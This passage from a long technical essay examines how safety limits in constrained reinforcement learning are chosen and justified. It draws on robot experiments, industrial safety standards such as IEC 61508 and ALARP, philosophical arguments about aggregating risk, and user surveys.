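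A budget schedule is harder to justify than a single limit, because it needs a starting point and a series of increases as well as a final value. The final value in the simmering experiment is 25, the same unexplained number as in the older benchmarks. A schedule would be easier to defend if each increase depended on evidence, such as a set number of test episodes that stay within the current budget.

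The cap on A-Lag's multiplier has a clearer meaning, which is that the penalty should reduce return by at most a quarter. Kwon and colleagues tried a series of fixed multipliers on training tasks and took the largest one up to which return stayed above 75% of its unpenalized value. But this is a tolerance on task performance, and the agent will go over budget if the budget requires a multiplier above the cap. The step size η also equals the cap, so the 75% rule affects how strongly the agent reacts to every overspent episode. Kwon and colleagues give no reason for choosing 75% over, say, 60% or 90%.

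A range of limits is easier to justify than a single limit, because the designer only has to be confident that the right value lies inside it. Making the range too wide mostly wastes training. The system's operator, who may know more about the conditions, then chooses the limit. Yao and colleagues give the example of a car that uses one limit on an empty highway and another in a crowded city. The operator can also watch the same policy at several limits before choosing, much as a designer would choose from a measured frontier. But loosening the limit no longer requires retraining, so an operator who is behind schedule could do it in a moment. The organisation would need a rule about who may change the limit and by how much.

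A relaxation cost makes the judgement explicit by setting how much return an additional unsafe step must bring. It is an exchange rate between return and safety, so it is probably easier to defend than a limit of 25 when the harm is wear on equipment, but not when it is injury. The method also loosens the limit most where unsafe behaviour adds the most return, so people near a valuable delivery route would face more risk than people near a less valuable one.

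## Reports from physical robots

A motor's data sheet may give the largest torque the motor should produce, but somebody has to choose how often a learned controller may exceed it. Engineers who run constrained learning on hardware tend to explain physical limits like this one well, but barely explain how often they allow the robot to exceed them.

### Bounds from the data sheet, frequencies from the designer

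Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking policies for seven simulated robots and ran them on two real four-legged ones, Raibo and Mini-cheetah. The robots had to follow speed commands over slopes, stairs and loose planks without cameras. The bounds on joint speed and torque came from each robot's description file, which lists what its motors can do. The researchers chose other bounds less formally. For example, they set the range of hip angles for the humanoid Atlas, which they only simulated, after watching online videos of the robot.

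They wanted the robots never to exceed these bounds, but that is hard to achieve when actions and surroundings vary at random, so they allowed a violation probability of 0.025, "a fairly small value". They use the same value for joint angle, speed and torque, for body contact and for posture, on robots weighing from 11 to 135 kg. It matches the benchmark default of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, though they mention no connection.

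The limit of 0.025 is looser than it looks. For the joint bounds, the cost at each step is the fraction of joints that are out of range. With 12 joints, the limit allows an average of 0.3 joints out of range, so one knee could exceed its torque bound 30% of the time if the other joints stayed within their bounds. For contact between the body and the ground, the cost is 1 at any step with contact, so the limit allows 90 seconds of contact per hour.

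In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, Raibo's measured violation frequencies were 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for speed and 0.002 for torque. If only one joint at a time exceeded its torque bound, the torque figure amounts to about 36 seconds of the walk. Kim and colleagues checked only what the robot's sensors measure directly, so they have no hardware figure for body contact, which could do more damage than a brief overload.

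### Frequencies that nobody chose

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained the light four-legged robot Solo-12 to climb stairs, a slope and a platform as high as its own body. Its motors should not produce more than 3 newton metres of torque. The formal problem includes a permitted frequency for each constraint, but the training method never uses it. Instead, each violation reduces the reward that the agent can still earn. At every step, the method multiplies all later reward by 1 − q, where

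$$q=\max_i\ p_i\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{v_i}{v_i^{\max}}\right).$$

Here $v_i$ is how far the robot exceeds bound i, $v_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i$ is a cap that the designer sets. For torque, the cap rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. With the cap at 0.25, if the torque violation stays at its worst recent level for ten steps (a fifth of a second), later rewards count for only about 6% of their original weight. Collisions of the knees or body and hard foot impacts have a cap of 1, so the worst violations cancel all later reward. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set every cap to 1, the robot learned nothing.

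With this method, a designer can penalize violations more heavily but can't set a target rate such as 0.5%, and learns the actual rate only after training. On the real robot, at least one joint exceeded the torque bound 0.5% of the time in one version and 1.7% of the time in another, which treated following the speed command as a constraint instead of a reward. The second version completed 91% of its attempts, compared with 79% for the first. The first version's rate may be lower partly because it attempted less, as it often wouldn't walk over the stairs sideways.

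These rates are not directly comparable with Raibo's. A frequency of 0.002 averaged over 12 joints means at least one joint exceeded its bound between 0.2% and 2.4% of the time.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), which studies a two-legged robot called Bolt, defines the permitted frequency of violations over discounted time, as does the formal problem for Solo-12. Later violations therefore count less. With Solo-12's discount factor of 0.99 and 50 decisions a second, the weight given to a violation halves for every 1.4 seconds later it occurs.

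Two papers on legged robots for work on the Moon also use termination probabilities. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates events the robot must always avoid, such as hitting something with a part other than a foot, from bounds it may break temporarily if necessary. The second group includes the bounds on joint position, speed and torque, which are the best documented because they come from operating ranges and nominal maximum values.

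*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports 5,000 evaluation episodes, presumably simulated. The policy never broke a hard constraint, but it exceeded one velocity limit 11.58% of the time. The paper describes this as the expected result of bounded termination probabilities, made worse by a conflict between the limit and the commanded speeds. This explanation accounts for a nonzero rate but gives no reason to consider 11.58% acceptable.

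### Permitted probabilities in online planning

Planners that check movements before making them can set an explicit limit on the probability of a violation. In *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) taught an arm of the da Vinci surgical research robot to tie knots faster than in its 100 demonstrations. At each step, SAVED proposes movements ten steps long and simulates each one several times with a learned model. It discards a movement if more than a fraction 1 − β of its simulations leave a 1 cm tube around the demonstrations. β was 0.8 on the real robot, which allows up to 20% of the simulations to leave the tube, and 1 in the simulated obstacle tasks, which allows no violations.

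Thananjeyan and colleagues explain the difference by saying that some risk helps the robot explore when the tube is so narrow. This justifies allowing some risk, but not choosing 20% over 10%. They varied β only on a simulated obstacle task, where lower values led to many more collisions.

A stricter β did not reliably make the real robot safer. A comparison planner with β = 1 rarely left the tube while tying knots, but almost never finished one. When tracing a figure of eight, it left the tube on nearly every attempt. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect the task required planning so far ahead that the planner's random search seldom found a movement that stayed inside.

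Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *CC-VPSTO*, did vary the permitted probability on hardware. A Franka arm had to cross a conveyor belt while a box moved along it at 5 cm per second and reversed direction at random. The user sets η, the permitted probability that a planned path hits the box. Three times a second, the planner simulates 100 possible movements of the box and counts how many would cause a collision. To allow for sampling error, it accepts a path only if the count is at most

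$$k=\max\Bigl\{k:\ \sum_{j=0}^{k}\tbinom{100}{j}\,\eta^{j}(1-\eta)^{100-j}\le 0.05\Bigr\}.$$

At η = 0.2, a path may collide in up to 13 of the 100 simulations, and at η = 0.1 in up to 4. For a positive η below about 0.03, even a path with no collisions would fail the test, in line with the 3/n rule. Brudermüller and colleagues acknowledge that the 5% in the formula isn't a strict guarantee, because the planner picks the path using the same 100 simulations.

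Higher values of η gave faster crossings and tended to give more collisions, but collisions stayed rare even at very high values. Each plan covers three seconds, but the arm replans after about a third of a second, so many of the predicted collisions lie in a part of the plan that the arm never carries out. η therefore differs from the collision probability of a whole crossing, which it greatly overstated in this experiment.

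Brudermüller and colleagues judged η = 0.4 a good compromise between speed and avoiding collisions in one set of simulated tests. They restrict the method to collisions that are undesirable but not catastrophic, such as hitting a box on a conveyor belt. If the robot could hit a person's hand, the designer would have to consult the standards on contact between humans and robots.

### A threshold that depends on how far ahead the robot looks

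Many of the same researchers who built SAVED also used the da Vinci robot to test a method that switches between two policies. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, had the arm move to within 2 mm of a target, using camera images, without touching printed obstacles. One policy pursues the target. A recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk of the proposed action exceeds a threshold ε. The risk is

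$$Q_{\text{risk}}=\sum_{k}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\,\Pr(\text{violation }k\text{ steps ahead}).$$

On the real robot, the risk threshold ε was 0.05 and the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.55. With these settings, a certain collision five steps ahead has a risk of 0.0503, just enough to trigger the recovery policy. At six steps, the risk is 0.028, which is too low to trigger it. One simulated navigation task used an ε of 0.3 and a $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ of 0.8, which also trigger recovery five steps before a certain collision. However, a 10% chance of collision on the next step is enough to trigger recovery on the real robot, while the simulated task requires more than 37.5%, so a published ε is hard to interpret without its discount factor.

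Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both numbers to maximise the ratio of successes to violations, after adding 1 to each count. This ratio implies a judgement about harm, because it ranks 100 successes with one collision (50.5) above 40 successes with none (41). Whether 60 more successes justify a collision depends on what the robot hits, but the ratio gives a collision the same weight for a delicate surgical arm as for a dot in a simulated maze.

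The sensitivity test used a simulated task, lifting a block without toppling the others. For a given $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, the number of violations stayed fairly low over a range of ε. On the real robot, every violation happened while the recovery policy was inactive, so the risk estimates were too low to activate it. Lowering ε would have helped only if those estimates were slightly below 0.05. A more accurate estimate may matter more, but training one requires examples of collisions. To collect them, the researchers steered the arm towards obstacles, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained violations.

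### Margins for the move to hardware

A policy trained in simulation may violate its limits more often on the real robot. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), a learned policy averaged 3.14 violations per second in simulation and 10.04 on hardware, mostly of torque limits. Adding a filter that adjusts the policy's commands to respect the limits eliminated violations in simulation, but some joint-speed violations remained on the real robot.

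Physical robots can also violate a constraint less often than they do in simulation. Raibo exceeded its joint-angle range with a frequency of 0.007 outdoors and 0.015 in simulation, though it exceeded its torque limit more often outdoors (0.002, compared with 0.001 in simulation). The terrain differed, so this comparison is rough.

One way to leave room for the gap is to start penalising the policy before it reaches the limit. Kim and colleagues add a term to the training objective for each constraint,

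$$\frac{1}{t}\log\bigl(d-J_C(\pi)\bigr),$$

where d is the limit on discounted cost that corresponds to 0.025. The term falls steeply as the cost approaches d, so the policy tends to settle below it. A smaller t makes the penalty felt earlier. These are simulated results for Raibo, all with the same permitted frequency of 0.025:

| t | Joint-angle frequency | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | Follows speed commands less well |
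| 100 | 0.015 | None reported |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | Breaks the limit on unwanted body motion |

The actual frequency changed almost sixfold while the stated limit stayed the same. Kim and colleagues used t = 100 for every robot, and the margin left by this setting probably helped Raibo stay within its limits outdoors.

A larger margin can increase violations. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes a penalty that starts at a chosen fraction of each limit. Raising that fraction from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the violation rate for upper-body joint acceleration from 0.10% to 0.16% and didn't affect how well the robot followed commands. Lowering it to 0.5 made training collapse, with high violation rates.

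Some tests also allow a small excess before they count a violation. The trials in *Safe Execution of RL Policies* ended when a joint exceeded its position limit by at least 1 degree or its speed limit by at least 5%. Even with that allowance, the policy without a filter lasted a median of 2.59 seconds out of a possible 60. Sensor noise may justify such allowances, but the resulting "violation rate" leaves out smaller excesses.

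### What the trials can show

| Source | Permitted level on hardware | Varied on hardware | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 0.025 per constraint | No | About 25 minutes of Raibo's sensor data |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | None set directly | No | 160 attempts per version |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, SAVED | 20% of simulations of a plan | No | 50 training attempts per run, then 20 knots |
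| Thananjeyan and colleagues, Recovery RL | Discounted risk of 0.05 | No | Three training runs per method |
| Brudermüller and colleagues | Several values of η | Yes | 70 crossings, in total or per value |

After training, SAVED tied 20 knots in 20 attempts. This shows, as no simulation could, that the learned movement works on the real arm, but 20 attempts are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 14%. The success rate during training was a little over 75%, and when a robot learns on hardware, failures in training can do as much damage as later ones. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which includes a four-legged robot learning in the real world, notes that nobody has yet guaranteed near-zero violations during learning.

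Solo-12's 160 attempts per version come from four separately trained policies, so the results can't be due to one lucky training run. That is enough data to detect large differences, such as 34 successes in 40 versus 17 in 40 on the sideways stairs. The difference on the platform, 34 versus 31, could easily be chance.

Permitted probabilities are hard to compare with as few trials as the conveyor-belt experiment had. The arm collided less often at η = 0.2 than at η = 0.1, which Brudermüller and colleagues plausibly attribute to high variance. If the true collision rates were 3% at η = 0.1 and 6% at η = 0.2, 70 crossings at each setting would still produce more collisions at η = 0.1 about one time in seven.

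Raibo's 25 minutes contain 150,000 control steps, enough to estimate how often ordinary walking on those routes overloads a joint. But consecutive steps are too alike to count as separate trials, so for rare events the total time matters more than the number of steps. Twenty-five minutes without a damaging fall would show only that such falls happen less than about seven times an hour.

Longer tests would measure the violation frequency more accurately, but they wouldn't show which frequency to permit. For torque, an engineer could find out by running spare motors above their rated torque for 0.5%, 2% and 10% of the time and recording how soon they fail. The permitted frequency would then have a physical basis, as the torque bound already does.

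## Who justifies the numbers: authors' arguments, safety standards and surveys

An engineer can determine how often a robot may exceed its torque bound by running spare motors until they wear out. Testing can't determine how often a robot may injure people, so that limit needs a supporting argument or someone with the authority to set it.

### Does safety saturate?

Ray and colleagues justify having a cost limit by arguing that safety saturates past some point, which fits some costs well. If the owner will scrap a robot after ten years, a gearbox that would last forty is no better than one that would last fifteen. But the argument fits injuries badly, because preventing one more injury always matters. Going from two injuries a year to one is worth as much as going from ten to nine.

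Their scoring rule is also hard to reconcile with saturation. Among agents that meet the limit, they prefer the one with the lower average cost over training, because equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. If so, the twentieth unsafe step in an episode matters as much as the thirtieth, and nothing saturates at 25. The scoring rule covers training while the limit applies to the finished policy, but their reason, that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events, holds for both.

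Ray and colleagues also point out that systems-safety engineers work by keeping a system away from hazards, which is a good reason to use constraints. They expect constraints to transfer between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. The rule may well transfer, but its numerical limit won't, because a robot that works among twice as many people needs a stricter limit per person to keep the total harm the same.

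### The case for zero

Wagner and colleagues want a limit of zero for catastrophic events because they see "no meaningful notion of an 'acceptable' amount of catastrophic failure". They accept positive limits for soft costs such as energy use, so much of the dispute is about which costs are soft.

Their examples show how difficult it can be to decide which constraints should be hard. They treat a self-driving car's speed limit in a safety-critical zone as a hard constraint, along with collisions. Driving 1 km/h over the limit near a school is slightly more dangerous than driving at the limit, but it is not a catastrophe. If any excess has a cost of 1, driving 1 km/h over counts the same as driving 40 km/h over. A graded cost for speed and a separate hard constraint on collisions would describe the harm better.

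The argument also infers too quickly that if an outcome is unacceptable, any probability of it is unacceptable too. Almost everyone accepts car journeys that carry some chance of a death, though hardly anyone would call a death acceptable. A town that required zero probability of a delivery robot hurting anybody would have to ban the robot, and the vans that replaced it would also carry some risk of hitting people.

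None of the methods that Wagner and colleagues tested, including their own, reached the target of zero on the harder benchmark tasks, and they recommend adding safeguards when the robot goes into use. Someone still has to choose a tolerance above zero to decide whether the trained policy is safe enough to release. Wagner and colleagues set a tolerance in their results table too. When marking the best return on each task, they consider only methods with a safety probability of at least 50%. This cutoff is for comparing algorithms, and surely nobody would release a robot on that basis, but they don't explain why they chose 50%.

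Zero is still a sensible training target where contact can kill. Wagner and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to a designer who raises the limit until the agent learns well and then treats the resulting limit as a tolerable amount of harm.

### Strict priority and its tolerance

A designer who puts objectives in a strict order of priority needn't know how safe an agent can be, but may still have to choose a number for the slack. Skalse and colleagues introduce this ordering with Asimov's laws of robotics, in which some objectives are categorically more important than others. Without slack, the smallest reduction in risk outweighs any amount of useful work, so a delivery robot that is marginally safer in its shed will stay there. Slack lets the robot leave, but the designer must then decide how much safety to give up for a delivery.

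In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow social and legal norms, Alcaraz (2026) objects to such numbers. One version of an earlier method by Neufeld keeps every action whose expected number of violations is within a threshold, then picks the most rewarding. Alcaraz calls this version more controversial than strict priority because the threshold may be somewhat arbitrary. He also reports a reply from Makarova and Abbas about a threshold in their own work, which is that in engineering such values would come from empirical studies and risk assessments. The reply is fair where somebody has done the assessment. The robot engineers in the previous section had data sheets for their torque bounds but no comparable source for the permitted frequencies.

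Alcaraz then proposes a tolerance of his own, which an expert has to set. It is a slack in the sense used here, and he illustrates it with three actions:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

With no slack the agent chooses a, with a slack of 0.3 it chooses c, and with a slack of 1 it chooses b.

He tested a slack of 1 on a simulated taxi. Two models, one of the taxi company and one of law enforcement, contain arguments for exceptions to the norms. The company's model, for instance, includes the argument that a late taxi may speed. Neither model contains an argument for driving on the pavement, but the taxi with slack took a short cut across it, while the taxi without slack didn't. So the stakeholders had a say in the exceptions to each norm, but the expert's tolerance let the taxi break a norm to which neither stakeholder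 had recognised an exception.

Alcaraz suggests that the slack could instead be a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. At 10%, the slack in the table is 0.1 and the agent chooses a. Adding a fourth action with ten expected violations, which the agent would never take, makes the agent less careful, because the gap grows to 10, the slack grows to 1, and the agent switches to b.

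### Leaving the choice to the user

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, divide the work differently. The user defines the undesirable behaviour and chooses δ, and the designer of the algorithm has to guarantee that

$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D))\le 0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, and g is positive if that solution is undesirable. The user only has to recognise bad outcomes and doesn't need statistics to balance them against performance.

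In their medical example, the algorithm adjusts how much insulin a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes injects before meals. A new treatment policy counts as undesirable if it makes dangerously low blood sugar more common than the current policy does. In 200 simulated trials, their algorithm never returned an undesirable policy, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often returned worse policies, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar.

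The δ in this guarantee is one minus the confidence level. At δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return a more dangerous treatment one time in twenty. The guarantee limits how often the patient's blood sugar falls too low only relative to the current treatment. That comparison justifies a threshold better than most benchmarks do, because a patient who already lives with a risk has reason to accept a treatment that doesn't raise it. People near a new robot have no such baseline, since their current risk from it is zero.

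Thomas and colleagues use "user" to mean the person who applies the algorithm to build something, who could be a scientist, a businessperson with a spreadsheet or a child with a robotics kit. For the insulin policy, the user might be a doctor or a device manufacturer, while the patient bears the risk. The framework makes δ easy to choose, but doesn't establish that the right person is choosing it.

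### How safety standards derive a tolerable rate

Regulated industries have a longer record of setting such numbers. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. Engineers who follow it list the hazardous events, estimate how often each would happen without protection and how serious it would be, and compare that frequency with a tolerable one. The gap is the risk reduction that safety functions, such as an emergency stop, must supply. The size of the gap determines a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, each level has a maximum rate of dangerous failure:

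| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 |

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. Its 2011 edition required the equivalent of level 2 in the safety-related parts of the control system unless a risk assessment justified something else. The 2025 edition gives more detailed requirements for individual safety functions and incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. That specification limits the force and pressure of contact for each region of the body. The pressure limits govern how hard a robot may press, not how often, but they draw on tests in which volunteers reported when pressure began to hurt, whereas a cost limit of 25 has no comparable basis.

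The hourly rate can be converted for comparison with benchmark settings. At ten decisions a second, a 1,000-step episode lasts 100 seconds, so there are 36 in an hour. The level 2 ceiling of one failure in a million hours becomes

$$\frac{0.000001}{36}\approx 0.000000028\ \text{per episode}.$$

At 36 episodes per hour, a violation probability of 0.001 per episode is about 36,000 times as high as a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a probability of 0.05 is 1.8 million times as high. A cost limit of 25 per episode allows an average of 900 unsafe steps per hour.

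These figures count different events. A dangerous failure means protective equipment won't work when someone needs it, whereas an unsafe step in Safety Gym may only mean a robot crossed a painted circle. The benchmark limit would match the level 2 rate if about one unsafe step in 900 million were as serious as a dangerous failure. The comparison rules out using benchmark limits as a guide to tolerable injury rates, but it doesn't show that benchmark agents are 36,000 times too dangerous.

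Testing alone could hardly confirm such a low rate for a learned policy. By the 3/n rule, it would take about three million hours without a failure, equivalent to a thousand identical robots running non-stop for 125 days. Engineers instead calculate these rates from the known failure rates of components, combined with duplicate channels and self-checks. A neural network has no such component failure rates, which is a practical reason to put a conventional safety function around it, in line with Wagner and colleagues' advice about safeguards.

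When a policy has a conventional safeguard, its δ determines how often the safeguard has to act. IEC 61508 applies the hourly rates above to safety functions that act more than once a year, because a failed safeguard will soon meet a situation that needs it, and treats those that act less often differently. Suppose the delivery robot makes 12,000 ten-minute trips a year, and its safeguard has to step in whenever the policy violates a constraint. The safeguard steps in about 120 times a year at δ = 0.01 per trip, and about 12 times at δ = 0.001. Both are more than once a year, so the stricter policy reduces interruptions but doesn't permit a less reliable safeguard. Reducing interventions to one a year would require a δ of about 0.00008. An engineer could defend that figure, since it follows from the number of trips and the way the standard classifies safeguards.

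### What makes a risk tolerable

The integrity levels translate a tolerable risk into requirements for equipment, but they don't set the tolerable risk. IEC 61508 bases it on the context and the current values of society. In Britain, employers must by law reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", and regulators speak of risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

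The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, set numerical limits for this principle in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally intolerable, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The ALARP test applies in between. The limit for workers reflects the most dangerous jobs that society had tolerated, and the limit for the public is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them. These limits are also judgements, and their authority comes from public consultation, the courts and a regulator that answers to Parliament.

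ALARP and the saturation argument differ on what should happen below the limit. An agent trained with a cost limit of 25 has no incentive to go below 25, whereas an employer under ALARP must keep reducing risk while further reductions require little sacrifice. When Spoor and colleagues tightened the limit from 25 to 10 on the circling task, the robot lost no measurable return. If its unsafe steps endangered people, ALARP would require the stricter limit, and would then require considering a limit of 5.

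The test also gives extra weight to safety. If an unsafe step does harm worth 4 units of return, plain cost–benefit analysis has the delivery robot take route B, which gains 5 units over route A for each unsafe step it adds. If "grossly disproportionate" means at least twice the harm, the owner has to give up any gain below 8 units to avoid an unsafe step, so the robot takes route A. British law sets no fixed multiple, so someone has to choose and defend one.

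### Many small risks

A probability threshold applied to each action separately can permit a series of actions that it would forbid as a whole. Jackson and Smith made this objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), against the view that killing an innocent person is always wrong. Someone who holds that view must say how probable innocence has to be for killing to be wrong. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it deliberately. If the probability that the skier is innocent is just under the threshold, shooting is permissible. If a second skier, equally likely to be innocent, threatens ten other people on another slope, shooting each skier is permissible, but shooting both is not, because the probability that at least one is innocent is over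 the threshold.

A limit on the violation probability per trip also lets risk accumulate over many trips. If each trip has a 0.0001 chance of injuring somebody and the limit is 0.001, every trip meets the limit. Over 10,000 independent trips, the chance of at least one injury is 63%.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that such constraints protect individuals. Each skier has a claim against being shot, but nobody has a claim against the combined probability, so there is no reason to add up the risks. For robots, the strength of this reply depends on whether the trips endanger different people or the same person. If the 10,000 trips pass 10,000 different people, each faces a risk of 1 in 10,000. If they all pass the same neighbour, that person faces the 63% risk, and the risks add up even on the individualist view. The robot's owner can expect one injury on average in either case, so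 it seems odd to regard the first as nobody's concern. The Health and Safety Executive considers both the risk to an individual and the risk to society, which seems right.

Another reply is to apply the threshold to a whole plan, such as a year of deliveries. This removes the inconsistency within the plan, but the result then depends on what counts as one plan. An owner whose fleet exceeds the threshold could split it between two companies so that each stays below it, even though the total risk is the same.

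Rates are harder to game, because at a given rate, doubling the hours doubles the expected harm, however anyone divides the work. But a rate per robot does not limit the size of the fleet. A thousand robots that each just meet the level 2 ceiling and work 2,000 hours a year will together have about two dangerous failures a year.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach offered a more formal defence in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), arguing that absolutists can handle risk within ordinary expected-utility theory. One way is to put an upper bound on the total value of lesser goods. No number of prompt deliveries would then justify a certain death, though enough of them could justify a very small chance of one. The designer would have to choose the bound, which fixes an exchange rate between deliveries and risk.

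### Asking people what they would accept

If tolerable risk depends on people's values, one way to set it is to ask them. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue that how far an agent should depart from its best plan to avoid side effects depends on users' tolerance, so setting the slack requires their feedback. They rank the task above avoiding side effects, so the slack is how much task performance the agent may give up to avoid, say, splashing pedestrians. They say this ordering is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects.

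Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, surveyed users about effects of the milder kind. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analysed 180 valid responses for each of two products:

| Side effect | Willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| Household robot sprays water on the wall | 77% |
| Self-driving car goes fast over potholes | 88% |
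| Self-driving car brakes hard at stop signs | 57% |

Tolerance fell as the effect became more severe. About half the respondents said the side effects wouldn't change their trust in the system, and another 34% for the household robot and 43% for the car said their trust might suffer if the effects continued.

These answers don't give a slack, because respondents were asked whether they would tolerate the side effect, not how much performance they would give up to avoid it. Saisubramanian's (2021) talk *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, which appears to cover the same survey, reports that users were generally willing to accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route, and more so for the car than for the household robot. The slides don't say how much longer. In the simulations that accompany the survey, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein try slacks of up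 to 25% of the best achievable cost, enough to turn a 20-minute journey into 25 minutes, but no survey answer supports that or any other figure.

What people would pay is the best indication of how strongly they feel. Of those willing to lay down a protective sheet for the household robot, 64% would buy the sheet for $10, or about 48% of all respondents. About 57% of all respondents would buy a $50 pothole sensor. Asking the same question at several prices would have produced a demand curve, and from that an exchange rate.

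*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* shows that a survey can produce an exchange rate, although its survey was about an AI program that decides welfare claims.

In this 2024 study, 987 people in the US compared a human official who took eight weeks with a program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. Those who answered from their own point of view would accept a 2.4-percentage-point loss of accuracy for a decision one week sooner. The analysis was exploratory, but a designer could turn a figure like this into a slack.

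Welfare claimants, who made up about a fifth of the participants, were more averse to the program than the others. A rate based on the whole sample would therefore mostly reflect people whom a wrongful rejection would never hurt. Surveys about robots can have the same problem. The driving survey asked about jolts to passengers, but a driver following a car that brakes hard at every stop sign might answer differently.

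### Learning the limit from judgements

People may find it easier to judge behaviour than to state a number. Li and colleagues ask people to compare pairs of runs and label each run safe or unsafe, and their method uses these judgements to learn a cost function whose limit is zero. This follows a suggestion by Ray and colleagues that human judgements could supply the cost function. They were answering the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want.

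Comparisons alone can't supply the limit. The model estimates the probability that people judge run 1 safer than run 2 as

$$\sigma\bigl(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\bigr),$$

where $\hat C$ is a run's learned cost, τ here stands for a run, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Adding 10 to the cost of every run leaves all the differences unchanged, so the comparisons fit equally well whether every run is under the limit or every run is over it. Only the safe and unsafe labels fix where zero lies. In Li and colleagues' formulation, a run is safe if its true cost is at or below a limit d. The method can therefore recover a limit that the labellers already have in mind, but it gives them no help in deciding on one.

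Labellers also don't set how often unsafe runs may happen, because they judge single runs while the constraint applies to the average cost. Suppose every safe run has a learned cost of −1 and every unsafe run a learned cost of 5. The average stays at or below zero if at most one run in six is unsafe. If unsafe runs had a learned cost of 9, the permitted share would be one in ten.

Part of the difference comes from a setting called the dead zone, which pushes the learned cost of unsafe runs above a chosen positive value. Li and colleagues introduce it because the usual model underestimates the cost of rare, severe runs. The dead zone makes the learned constraint stricter and also influences how often unsafe runs are permitted. A designer who wants to base that frequency on the labellers' judgment would have to ask them about it separately, perhaps by showing them batches of a hundred runs.

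### Who should choose what

A benchmark author needs a number that separates good algorithms from bad ones. A limit of 25 can do that even if it would allow an intolerable amount of harm in practice, which is fine as long as nobody copies it into a product. The author could help prevent that by stating what the number is for.

An engineer knows how the robot fails and can convert an annual risk into a rate per trip, measure the trained policy and choose the safeguards. This expertise is enough to set limits on wear and breakage, where the owner pays for the damage, but it doesn't entitle the engineer to decide what risk a stranger should bear. Ray and colleagues leave the threshold to "the human designer", who is often an engineer.

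Users can reasonably choose limits for themselves when they bear both the harms and the benefits. For example, a limit-conditioned policy would let a passenger choose a bumpier ride to avoid arriving late. Passengers shouldn't be able to change how much distance the car keeps from cyclists, because the cyclists would bear the risk.

The people most exposed to the delivery robot walk along the canal and may never order anything from it. They can't consent to each trip, and most won't know that the robot has a cost limit. A regulator can act for them by capping the risk to any one person, as the Health and Safety Executive does for other hazards, and by requiring the owner to show why a safer route would cost too much. To check the owner's argument, the regulator would need the measured return–cost frontier as well as the limit, because a policy that meets the limit may still be far more dangerous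 than one that earns almost the same return.
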